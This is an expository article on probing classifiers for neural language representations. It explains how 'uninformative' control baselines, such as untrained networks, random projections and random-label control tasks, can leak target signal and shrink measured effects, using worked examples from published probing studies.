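# Leaky controls in probing: when the "uninformative" baseline still carries the target signal

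## What an uninformative control is and how it leaks

A probing experiment tests what a neural network's internal activations encode. A network that processes text turns each word into a vector of activations, a long list of numbers called the word's *representation*. Researchers collect many representations, label each word with some property, such as its part of speech, and train a small classifier, the *probe*, to predict that property, the *target*, from the vector. If the probe does well on words that were not in its training data, researchers usually infer that the representation encodes the target. The method came from neuroscience, where researchers had been training classifiers on brain recordings for over a decade before anyone tried it on language models (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, *Probing artificial neural networks*, 2021).

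A probe's score means little by itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, imagines an experiment that ends with a performance of 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number?" Researchers usually answer by running a second experiment, the *control*, which has the same setup but is meant to exclude the target signal. They subtract the control's score from the probe's to get the *measured difference*. But many controls still contain some of the target signal, and the subtraction removes that part from the measured difference.

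### A part-of-speech probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence it appears in. They used the Penn Treebank, an English corpus in which every word is labeled with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, predicted the correct tag for 97.2 percent of words from ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6 percent from its second.

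These figures can be compared with the *floor*, the score that a probe can reach with no information about the target. The floor is rarely zero. If 90 percent of the words in a test set are nouns, a probe that answers "noun" every time scores 90. *Probing with Noise* (2022) sets its floor in two ways. One is to make random predictions on the test set, which ignores how common each label is. The other is to train the probe on random vectors, from which it can learn only the label frequencies. In the noun example, random vectors give a floor of about 90, while random predictions between two labels give 50. A researcher who uses the lower floor will therefore credit the representation with 40 points that come from the label frequencies.

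Always guessing the most common of the 45 tags would score far below 96.6, so both ELMo layers are far above the floor. But a probe can beat the floor for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. A strong probe can memorise which words go with which tags, as long as it can tell the words apart from their vectors. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the same work, compares this to training a network to label a camera's pictures, which wouldn't show that the camera had learned to classify images. A *nuisance* is anything other than the effect under study that raises the score and that the control ought to share. Probe capacity is the standard example.

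Hewitt and Liang probed an untrained network, a recurrent network with random weights running on top of ELMo's word vectors, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 96.3 on it, against 96.6 on ELMo's second layer. With a slightly more powerful probe, a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer, the untrained network scored 97.1 and the second layer 97.0. They warn that a reader who only subtracted the untrained network's score from the second layer's might think that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech. They argue that it does, based on a different control that gives each word a random label.

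### Two demands on a control

A good control shares the nuisance factors but lacks the signal. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) uses a hypothetical experiment on coffee and blood pressure. To measure the effect of caffeine, a researcher compares ordinary coffee with decaffeinated coffee, because the two drinks share the fluid and the other compounds but differ in caffeine. If the decaffeination left half the caffeine in the cup, the comparison would still cancel out the effect of the fluid, but it would also cancel out part of the effect of the caffeine.

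Epidemiologists use "negative controls", stand-ins for the exposure or the outcome under study, to detect bias. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) says a valid one must meet two conditions: it has no causal link to the variable of interest, and it has the same sources of bias. The paper adds that a perfect match is often unavailable, and advises researchers to write down beforehand how close a match they will accept.

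In probing, an uninformative control must carry no information about the target, and the lack of a causal link is not enough to ensure this. A probe uses any statistical regularity it can find, so a control that merely correlates with the target will score above the floor. A control's *leak* is the part of its score above the floor that comes from target information it still carries.

### What a leak costs

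The effect of a leak on the result follows from adding and subtracting the floor:

score(real) − score(control) = [score(real) − floor] − [score(control) − floor]

The measured difference is the real representation's distance from the floor minus the control's distance from the floor. If the control has no nuisance to account for, its whole distance from the floor is leak, and each point of leak reduces the measured effect by one point. In an invented example, the floor is 50, the control scores 70 and the real representation scores 90. The measured difference is then 20, half of the real representation's 40-point distance from the floor.

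The identity holds for any scores, but it doesn't determine how much of the control's 20 points is leak and how much is nuisance. The true effect depends on that split, as three readings of the same scores show.

| The control's 20 points above the floor | True effect | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| All leak | 40 | 20 |
| 10 nuisance, 10 leak | 30 | 20 |
| All nuisance | 20 | 20 |

A researcher sees only the right-hand column. Finding the values in the middle column requires a separate test of whether the control carries the target signal. The table also simplifies by treating the contributions of signal and nuisance as additive. A probe may get the same word right from either one, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the contributions overlap when accuracy is near that limit.

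A smaller difference is also harder to tell from chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to comparing language models, gives a sample-size formula that serves just as well for two probes scored on the same test items. For one scored answer per item it comes to

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × v / δ²

where n is the number of items and δ the difference that the researcher hopes to detect. The variance v is that of the item-by-item gap between the two scores. The constants fix the risks: z₁ is 1.96 for a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and z₂ is about 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of catching a real difference. Since δ enters as a square, half the difference needs four times the items. The guide's own example has v at 1/9 and a difference of 3 points, and needs 969 questions. If a leak cuts those 3 points to 1.5, the same calculation asks for nearly 3,900. The factor of four is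 only rough, because v moves too: a control that closely resembles the real representation tends to fail on the same items, which lowers the variance and wins some of the loss back.

This doesn't matter much for large effects, but it does for gaps of a few points or less, like those between ELMo and the untrained network. With the same v, a 40-point difference needs six items and a 20-point difference needs 22, which any test set has. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, a 2-point accuracy gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, reviewed existing papers and datasets in language processing and concluded that experiments too small to detect the effects being studied were common.

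More data can make the shrunken difference statistically significant, but it won't undo the shrinkage. The same problem occurs in clinical trials when patients in the control arm obtain the treatment. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* explains that this dilutes the estimated efficacy because the two arms become more alike than intended. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* adds that a larger sample alone cannot fix this.

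### Agreement and dependence

A control can match the original labels most of the time and still carry no information about them. Suppose a dataset's labels are 90 percent "noun" and 10 percent "verb", and a researcher shuffles them at random. A word's real and shuffled labels are both "noun" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both "verb" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so about 82 percent of the labels will match. This match comes from the label frequencies alone, and knowing a word's shuffled label does not improve a guess about its real one.

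A control is uninformative if it is statistically independent of the target. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) prove that such an input gives no information about the target to any family of probes, however powerful. A probe trained on fully shuffled labels can do no better on new words than answer "noun" every time, which scores 90, so the floor is 90.

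In another example, a thousand words are half nouns and half verbs, and they fall into two groups. Words that come straight after "the" or "a" are 90 percent nouns, and the rest are 90 percent verbs. This time the researcher shuffles labels only within each group. The same calculation again gives an 82 percent match with the real labels, but the shuffled labels keep everything that the group predicts. A probe that can read off the group gets 90 percent of them right, where the floor is now 50 percent. The group supplies about 0.53 bits of information about a word's shuffled label, exactly as much as it supplies about the real one. So although both controls match the real labels 82 percent of the time, the earlier control is uninformative and this one leaks up to 40 percentage points of accuracy.

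Whether those 40 points are a leak depends on the question. People shuffle within groups to hold the group constant, so that the control shares it. This is the right shuffle for measuring what the representation holds beyond the preceding word. But if the question is whether the representation encodes part of speech at all, the group is part of the signal, and the 40 points are a leak.

Fully shuffling the labels does bring probes down to about chance in practice. *The Model's Tell* (2026) reports probes for attempts to extract a language model's hidden instructions, and as a check it retrained them on randomly shuffled labels. Across eight models, the retrained probes had AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.528. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 whatever the class split. A representation designed to exclude the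 target can still carry some of it. *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias* (2026), a particle physics study, splits a network's representation into a branch for the physics and a branch for nuisances. A probe for five data domains fell to 0.200, which is chance for five classes, when its labels were shuffled. But the nuisance branch still predicted the physics with an AUC of 0.562, so the split had reduced the physics information there without removing it. Using that branch as an uninformative control would therefore subtract a small part of the physics signal.

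### Two measures of information

A control is uninformative if it is independent of the target. However, most controls in probing are computed from the same text as the real representation, so they nearly always have some dependence on the target. The amount varies with the measure used.

Shannon's mutual information is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the target, for an observer with unlimited computing power. No computation on the input can increase it (the data processing inequality), and reversible transformations leave it unchanged. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that assigning each distinct sentence its own whole number therefore gives the same mutual information with any property as the representations of BERT, a well-known language model. A network with random weights also keeps all of a sentence's information about the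 target if it maps different sentences to different vectors. By Shannon's measure, building such controls more carefully does not make them less informative.

Probes don't have unlimited computing power, so Xu and colleagues replace the ideal observer with a limited one. Take a family V of predictors, for instance all linear probes. Write H_V(Y) for the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) that any member of V can reach on target Y without seeing the input, and H_V(Y | X) for the lowest it can reach when it sees input X. The *usable information* is the difference:

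I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information. Otherwise, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text and its encrypted version under RSA, a public-key cipher. With unlimited computation, either can be worked out from the other, so both have the same Shannon information about the text's topic. But for any practical language-processing system, the encrypted version has close to zero usable information. It would therefore be a good empty control for a linear probe, even though it has as much Shannon information about the topic as the original text.

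The leak has a simple form in these terms. Let a researcher score probes by the average log-probability of the right label. The floor is then −H_V(Y), and a representation's height above the floor is its usable information. Hewitt and colleagues observe that the ordinary subtraction estimates

I_V(representation → Y) − I_V(control → Y)

and where the control was supposed to be empty, the term after the minus sign is the leak, in bits.

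A control is also "empty" only for a given family of probes. A researcher may check a control with a linear probe, find that it scores at the floor, and then run the main experiment with a multilayer perceptron that extracts much more information from it. Hewitt and Liang's figures may show a small example of this. Moving from the linear probe to the perceptron raised the untrained network's score by 0.8 points and that of ELMo's second layer by 0.4, which turned a small lead for ELMo into a tiny deficit, though differences this small may well be noise. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call the extreme case "decoding from the retina". A strong enough decoder can find objects in the retina's activity, but this does not show that the retina recognises objects.

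### The opposite fault

A control can also go wrong by lacking a nuisance factor that is present in the real condition. In the coffee experiment, the researcher might compare coffee drinkers with people who sit quietly and drink nothing. But Hunter and colleagues remark that drinking any fluid can raise blood pressure for a while in some people, so part of the difference comes from the fluid. Similarly, suppose a probe's floor is 50 and the real representation scores 65 only because the probe has found a superficial cue. A control without the cue scores 50, and the researcher reports a 15-point effect where there is none.

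*Excess Separability* (2026) deals with such a case in detecting benchmark contamination, where a language model has seen test items during training. A probe learns to separate two sets of items by the model's activations, but it may do so using surface differences between the sets, such as wording. Assigning labels at random removes these differences along with any others, so a random-label control can't rule out that explanation. The paper therefore requires a further control, the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences alone.

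With both faults in play, and with the same simplification as in the table,

measured difference = true effect + missing nuisance − leak

A leak hides real effects, while a missing nuisance creates false ones. If a control's only flaw is a leak, a clear positive difference is safe evidence, since the true effect can only be larger, but a difference near zero is hardly evidence of anything. If the control is missing a nuisance, a positive difference is suspect. The two errors can also cancel. According to *Negative controls*, an article on the caveats of the method in epidemiology, a result close to null can come from opposing biases that mask each other.

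A control can fail by not sharing the real experiment's nuisances or by keeping some of the target signal, and fixing one fault can easily cause the other. A control that resembles the real experiment more closely shares more of its nuisances, but is also likely to keep more of the signal.

### When a strong baseline is no fault

Some controls contain target information on purpose. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the probes predict from a model's hidden state whether it will answer a question correctly, or whether it will refuse where it might have given a wrong answer. The wording of the question already reveals some of this, so the paper uses two baselines, the majority class and a text classifier that sees the prompt but not the hidden state, and counts only the probe's improvement over the stronger one. The text classifier carries a good deal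 of target information by design, because the claim is about information inside the model that a reader of the prompt could not have had.

The same goes for the untrained network in the part-of-speech experiment. Subtracting its score of 96.3 from 96.6 shows that training ELMo's contextual layers adds 0.3 points to a linear probe's accuracy. But that difference doesn't show whether the second layer encodes parts of speech. Answering that question requires comparing 96.6 with the floor, after an allowance for nuisances, because the untrained network's score is mostly signal that both networks have.

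Even for the narrower question, subtracting the baseline's score can mislead. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes a word's tag only when the word's identity doesn't determine it. Because most words are unambiguous, this representation would score below a baseline of plain word vectors. Subtraction would then give a negative result, even though the representation holds exactly the information the baseline lacks. They propose giving the probe both the baseline and the representation and measuring what the representation adds, which is known as conditioning on the baseline.

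## Untrained networks and random projections as baselines

An untrained network has the same layers and connections as the network under study, but its weights are random. Researchers give it the same text and the same probe, so the two experiments share most of their nuisance factors and differ only in the effects of training. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used an untrained version of the language model GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They reason that probing aims to inspect what a model acquired in pre-training, so an ideal probe should score low on the untrained version.

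Engineers have long relied on random networks to preserve information in their input. In reservoir computing, they leave the weights of a recurrent network random and train only a classifier that reads its state, as in probing an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman (2018) mention in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that people have used reservoir computing for speech recognition, language modeling and time series prediction.

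### Why random weights keep the input

The simplest untrained network is a random linear map. It multiplies an input vector x of d numbers by a matrix W of random numbers, which gives an output h = Wx of D numbers. If D is at least d and the entries of W come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, the map is one-to-one with probability 1. Two different inputs could share an output only if one column of W fell exactly into the space spanned by the other columns, and that space has zero volume. The formula

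x = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀh

then recovers the input from the output, so h has all the information that x has about any target Y. A trained network f starts from the same x, and by the data processing inequality its representation cannot hold more:

I(f(x); Y) ≤ I(x; Y) = I(Wx; Y)

By Shannon's measure, the trained network can at best tie with the random map.

There is no equally short proof that random networks with non-linear steps preserve information about their inputs, because a step such as setting negative values to zero can map different inputs to the same output. In experiments, however, these networks also preserve much of that information.

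A one-to-one linear map W also leaves the information usable by a linear probe unchanged, because any weighted sum of the input x can be written as a weighted sum of Wx, and vice versa. As a control, such a projection is therefore equivalent to the raw input, and any target signal a linear probe could find in the input can also be found in the projection.

Training can still change how much information a probe can use. It can rearrange the input so that a simple probe can compute a word's part of speech with one weighted sum instead of learning each word's tag separately. The gap in probe performance between a trained network and the same network with random weights measures this rearrangement, and its size depends on how much the probe can learn.

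### Untrained LSTMs and the probe's training data

Zhang and Bowman compared training tasks by how much syntax a network learns from them. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on language modeling, translation, predicting an adjacent sentence, and reproducing the input. They also tested an untrained LSTM with random weights and random word vectors. Their probe, a perceptron with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, predicted a word's Penn Treebank part-of-speech tag from the LSTM's hidden state for that word.

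They trained the probe on all the labeled sentences, on 10 percent of them and on 1 percent. They also used a baseline without a network, which gives each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data. The table shows accuracies for the first layer of the untrained LSTM and of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Probe training data | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM | Language model | Gap between the networks |
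|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |

The gap grows from 3 points to 20 across the three rows, even though the networks are identical. Supertagging, which gives each word one of 1,327 tags describing how it combines with its neighbors, showed the same pattern. The first-layer gap was 7.6 points with all the data, 13.1 with a tenth and 23.0 with a hundredth.

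Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that the probe can read the identities of nearby words from a random hidden state and, with enough examples, memorize which word combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a neighboring word from a hidden state, and the untrained LSTMs beat all the trained ones. The trained networks do better at tagging even though they keep less information about which words are nearby, so Zhang and Bowman conclude that trained networks capture syntax beyond word identity.

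The random word vectors fit this account. Before any LSTM layer processes them, they are arbitrary identifiers for words, and a probe trained on all the data scored 90.2 on them, about the same as the most-frequent-tag baseline. The random LSTM layer mixes in the neighboring words and raises the score to 93.7. When the probe is trained on only 1 percent of the data, the same mixing lowers the score from 79.1 to 74.5, presumably because the probe sees too few of the word combinations to learn them.

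The untrained LSTM's score is hard to divide between leak and nuisance. Memorisation by the probe is a nuisance, but the probe can only memorise because the hidden state identifies the word, and a word's identity is real information about its tag. The score depends on both the memorisation and this information. The gap is also not a clean measure of usable information, because usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family, while a real probe has to find a good one from a limited number of examples.

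The amount of data used to train the probe can reverse the result. The first layer of an LSTM trained with attention to reproduce its input, on 63 million sentences, scored 91.8 when the probe had all the data, 1.9 points below the untrained LSTM. When the probe had 1 percent of the data, the layer scored 80.1, which is 5.6 points above the untrained LSTM. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would conclude that this training had either removed or added information about parts of speech, depending on which one they ran.

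### Random sentence encoders

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) probes networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. It uses ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. Some test for surface properties, such as the sentence's length or which of 1,000 words it contains, and others for structure or meaning, such as the tense of the main verb or whether two adjacent words have been swapped. The paper compares three architectures, each either untrained or trained on one of seven tasks.

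Conneau and colleagues gave their untrained encoders word vectors from fastText, which learns them from large amounts of text. They describe these encoders as random projections of the word vectors. These controls therefore contain a trained component, unlike Zhang and Bowman's. According to Zhang and Bowman, Conneau and colleagues' untrained encoders beat many trained ones on several of the tasks, including word content.

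The tense task shows how such a control can leak without the probe memorising the target words. Conneau and colleagues kept the verb forms in the test set out of the training set, so the probe cannot rely on having learned which verbs are past tense. But pre-trained word vectors encode tense, and in 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. An average of the word vectors therefore contains most of the information needed to predict the main verb's tense.

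Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, asked how much trained sentence encoders gain over random ones. They built three random encoders on the same kind of pre-trained word vectors:

- a random projection, which multiplies each word vector by one random matrix and then pools the results, for example by taking the largest value in each dimension
- a random LSTM
- an echo state network, a random recurrent network tuned so that the influence of early words fades

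They compared these with InferSent, which was trained on sentence pairs that people had labeled for whether one follows from the other, and with SkipThought, which was trained for about a month to predict adjacent sentences. Across ten ordinary language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review, InferSent beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average. SkipThought scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, but it used older word vectors, so that comparison isn't entirely fair.

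Conneau and colleagues took the strong scores of untrained encoders as a sign that some architectures have priors that suit sentences. Wieting and Kiela's random projection has almost no architecture but does nearly as well on many tasks. Wieting and Kiela attribute most of the performance to the word vectors.

They also ran Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks. The table gives five of them, with the majority-class score as the floor.

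| Task | Floor | Random projection | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which word is present | 0.5 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of main verb | 50.0 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 5.0 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| Adjacent words swapped | 50.0 | 49.8 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Odd word inserted | 50.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

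On tense, InferSent scores 36.8 points above the floor but only 0.2 above the echo state network, so subtracting the echo state network's score instead of the floor removes over 99 percent of the effect. InferSent's vectors still encode tense, about as accessibly as the random network's vectors do, because both networks get it from their input.

In the task with swapped words, by contrast, the random projection carries no information about the target. Pooling ignores word order, so the vector is the same whether or not two words have changed places, and the score of 49.8 is at the floor. The one-to-one argument applies to the multiplication by a random matrix, but not to the pooling that follows. The echo state network is also random and untrained, but it processes the words in order, so its output does carry information about the target, and it scores 62.9. InferSent scores 7.5 points above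 the projection but 5.6 points below the echo state network, so the choice of control changes the sign of its measured effect.

The width of the control also matters. Wieting and Kiela cite Thomas Cover's 1965 result that mapping data non-linearly into a space with more dimensions makes the classes more likely to be linearly separable. With 4,096 dimensions, InferSent scored 90.8 on classifying questions by type and the echo state network scored 87.9. They then widened the echo state network to 24,576 dimensions and randomly projected InferSent's vectors to the same size. The echo state network, still untrained, now scored 92.2 and InferSent 90.6. They recommend that a baseline have the same number of dimensions as the encoder under study. This is good advice for controlling nuisance factors, but a wide random encoder also makes more of the input available to a linear probe.

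### GPT-2 and its random copy

Li and colleagues made a random copy of GPT-2 by resetting all its parameters, which left no trained component. They used the small version, with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, and probed it on five tasks from OntoNotes, a labeled text collection. Their perceptron probe takes a learned mixture of all the layers as input.

For parts of speech, the probe scored 94.01 percent on the pretrained model and 47.89 percent on the random copy. Always guessing the most common tag scores 12.58 percent, so the pretrained model is 81.4 points above guessing and the random copy is 35.3 points above it. Subtracting the random copy's score from the pretrained model's leaves 46.1 points, which removes 43 percent of the pretrained model's gain over guessing (35.3 / 81.4). The same calculation for all five tasks gives the following.

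| Task | Pretrained | Random copy | Floor | Gain over floor | Gain over copy | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.01 | 47.89 | 12.58 | 81.4 | 46.1 | 43% |
| Type of phrase | 82.09 | 45.24 | 35.66 | 46.4 | 36.9 | 21% |
| Type of named entity | 88.43 | 35.87 | 15.91 | 72.5 | 52.6 | 28% |
| Semantic role | 84.13 | 53.05 | 33.36 | 50.8 | 31.1 | 39% |
| Coreference | 87.05 | 78.33 | 78.33 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0% |

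On coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the probe on the random copy did exactly as well as always giving the most common answer, so subtracting the copy's score removes none of the gain. On the other four tasks, the subtraction removes between a fifth and two fifths of the gain. Some of that may not be leakage, because a probe that memorises words would also raise the copy's score. But a random network has not learned any grammar, so whatever it contributes beyond the label frequencies must come from information in the text.

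Li and colleagues tried two other ways of reading out the part of speech. One was a linear probe (logistic regression) on the last layer only. The other was prompting, in which they put the word in question after the sentence and trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to make GPT-2 predict the right label as the next token.

| Method | Pretrained | Random copy | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
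| Perceptron | 94.01 | 47.89 | 43% |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 38.84 | 34% |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 0.7% |

All three methods were applied to the same random network, so the information in it was the same, but the methods differ in how much of it they can extract. The two conventional probes also read different layers, so capacity may not explain all of the difference between them. With prompting, the answer has to pass through the random network's layers and come out as a next-token prediction, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in those layers hinders learning.

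Li and colleagues count the low score in prompting's favor because it shows that the method learns little of the task by itself. The random copy is close to an empty control for prompting, but the score of 13.14 does not mean that the copy lacks information about parts of speech, because the perceptron scored 47.89 on it. In their other check, Li and colleagues gave each word a random tag, and prompting instead looked the least selective of the three methods.

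The perceptron's 47.89 is also far below the 93.7 that Zhang and Bowman's probe reached on an untrained LSTM. The architectures, texts and tag sets differ, so no single cause can account for the gap. One possible cause is that Li and colleagues trained their probes for one pass through the data, while Zhang and Bowman kept lowering the learning rate until further training had little effect. More passes would probably help a probe that has to memorise words one at a time. If so, the 43 percent is partly due to the training schedule.

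### What training added, and what the network encodes

As with ELMo and its untrained counterpart, a random copy is the right control for measuring what training added, but not for testing whether the network encodes a property. Wieting and Kiela wanted to know whether a month of training or a large set of human labels was worthwhile, so information that a random encoder already passes on should not count towards the benefit. Li and colleagues wanted to know what GPT-2 had learned in pre-training. For both purposes, it is right to subtract the target information in the control.

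Belinkov draws the moderate conclusion that researchers should interpret a probe's score on learned features relative to its score on random ones. This is sound as long as they use the random-feature score as a second reference point alongside the floor.

Even for the question it suits, the random copy gives a less definite answer than it appears to, because the result depends on the probe. The gap between Zhang and Bowman's networks was 3 or 20 points, depending on the probe's training data. Belinkov also reports Pimentel and colleagues' argument that researchers should use the most complex probe available because it best estimates the information in a representation. With a perfect probe and unlimited data, however, a one-to-one random map would do at least as well as any trained network, so the measured benefit of training would be zero or negative. The comparison is only informative with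 a limited probe, so researchers need to justify the limit.

The difference between a trained network and its baseline is also a net figure, because training discards some information while making other information easier to use. SkipThought scored 17.2 points below the random projection at identifying which word a sentence contains, but 19.6 points above it at detecting swapped words. If a target depends on both kinds of information, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

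The choice of which parts to randomise also matters. Conneau and colleagues, and Wieting and Kiela, kept trained word vectors, so the difference between their trained and randomised models shows what the trained encoder adds to those vectors. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, so their difference also includes what its trained word vectors contribute. Researchers face the same choice when they train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few dictionary directions, on randomised transformers.

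### Practice in 2026

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five language models for factors people weigh when assigning blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. One control multiplies the model's hidden state by a random matrix that reduces it to 64 numbers. They call this "a compression comparison, not a label-independent chance baseline", because the 64 numbers are still a projection of the original representation.

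The mathematics supports their label. Their matrix preserves the squared distance between two hidden states on average, with a standard deviation of √(2/64), or about 18 percent. Two groups of hidden states that are far apart will therefore usually stay apart, and a probe can still separate them.

Yu and colleagues shuffled the training labels for a chance baseline, and those probes stayed near 50 percent balanced accuracy. Probes on the full hidden states approached 90 percent for intention and obligation in the three larger models, and they generally beat the probes on the compressed states of 64 numbers. That gap shows how much easier the full state is to read than the compressed one. Subtracting the compressed score to test whether a model represents intention at all would discard any signal that survived the compression. A third control used only short character sequences from the text,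 to check how much of the score surface wording could explain.

Other recent work uses a single property of the input as the baseline instead of a random network. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trains a linear probe to predict, before a language model writes any code, whether its program will pass the tests. The probe had an AUC of 0.881, against 0.657 for a baseline that sees only the length of the prompt. Since guessing gives 0.5, prompt length alone accounts for 41 percent of the probe's improvement over chance. The paper treats length as a confound and, in a separate configuration, removes each activation's linear dependence on it before probing. However, longer tasks may really be harder, in which case length is part of the signal. Readers can judge this for themselves because they know exactly what the control contains, whereas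 it is much harder to list everything that a random network retains.

*Inside the Loop* (2026) uses shuffled labels and an untrained model as controls for different experiments. The paper studies transformers that apply the same block of layers several times to follow a chain of links from one node to the next. Its probes try to read off the node reached after each step, and their control is a probe fitted to shuffled labels. The untrained model is the control for an experiment that copies internal states from a run with a different starting node to check whether the model relies on them for its answer. An untrained model is a better control for this experiment than for probing, because it may well hold the information about the starting node but has never learned to turn that information into an answer.

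## Random labels assigned to each word

A control can also replace the labels and leave the representation unchanged. Hewitt and Liang's *control task* gives each word a random label in place of its true tag. The random labels contain no grammar, so Hewitt and Liang treat a probe's score on them as a sign of how much the probe can memorise. But the probe has to recognise a word before it can recall that word's label, and part-of-speech tagging also depends largely on recognising words.

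### Building a control task

A *word type* is a vocabulary entry, such as "run", and each occurrence of it in a text is a token. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure has four steps:

1. For each word type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, giving each tag a probability equal to its share of the tokens in the corpus.
2. Put that tag on every token of the type, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective throughout the training and test data.
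3. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

With fully shuffled labels, no probe can do better than guessing. A control task instead gives every token of a word type the same random label, so a probe can learn the label of any word it sees in training. The highest possible score is therefore the share of test tokens whose word type also occurs in the training data, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

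These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large perceptron scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its advantage on the real tags may come from its greater expressive power. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real tags and removes much of the memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way of restraining a probe, but the large perceptron's selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 when it was used.

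Hewitt and Liang built a similar control for finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. They randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A perceptron probe found 92.3 percent of the real attachments and 93.0 percent of the random ones, giving a selectivity of −0.7. This shows only that the perceptron learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than it learned English syntax. It is not a sensible measure of what ELMo encodes, since the probe still found over nine tenths of the real attachments.

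### Two ELMo layers and an untrained network

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare representations. The table adds ELMo's second layer and the untrained network. The random-tag scores are the published accuracies minus the published selectivities.

| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: random | Linear: selectivity | Perceptron: real | Perceptron: random | Perceptron: selectivity |
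|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The second layer has higher selectivity than the first, even though its accuracy is lower. With the linear probe, accuracy drops from the first layer to the second by 0.6 points on the real tags and 6.0 points on the random ones. The second layer's selectivity is therefore 5.4 points higher, entirely because the probe does worse on the random labels.

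Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify words from it and use their identities to predict tags. They apply the same reasoning to the untrained network, where a probe is about as accurate as one on the second layer. Since a probe on the second layer has less access to word identity, its accuracy must come from something ELMo learned about context.

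This argument is sensible, but it uses the control score to measure how easily a probe can identify words, which does not require the subtraction. The pattern is also less uniform than they say. They describe the second layer as more selective for every probe on both tasks, but a bilinear probe, the simplest they tried for grammatical attachment, has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

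### Word identity on both sides of the subtraction

Most English words nearly always take the same part-of-speech tag, which is why Zhang and Bowman's most-frequent-tag baseline scored 89.9 percent. A representation that identifies the word therefore contains most of the information needed to predict its tag. Word identity also raises accuracy on the control task, so subtracting that accuracy penalizes the representation for encoding information about part of speech.

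In an invented example, representation A stores only the correct tag of each token, while representation B also stores the identity of the word, in separate dimensions. A linear probe gets every tag right with either. On the control task, a probe on B can learn a label for every word and might score 97, while a probe on A cannot tell one noun from another and might score 25. Selectivity is then 75 for A and 3 for B. B contains all of A's information about parts of speech in an equally readable form, so the 72-point gap comes entirely from B's extra information about words.

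Even A would probably score above the floor on the control task, because some tags nearly determine the word. Almost every token with the Penn Treebank tag TO is the word "to", so a probe that can read the tag can also learn that word's random label. Grammatical information alone therefore raises the control score to the extent that tags identify words.

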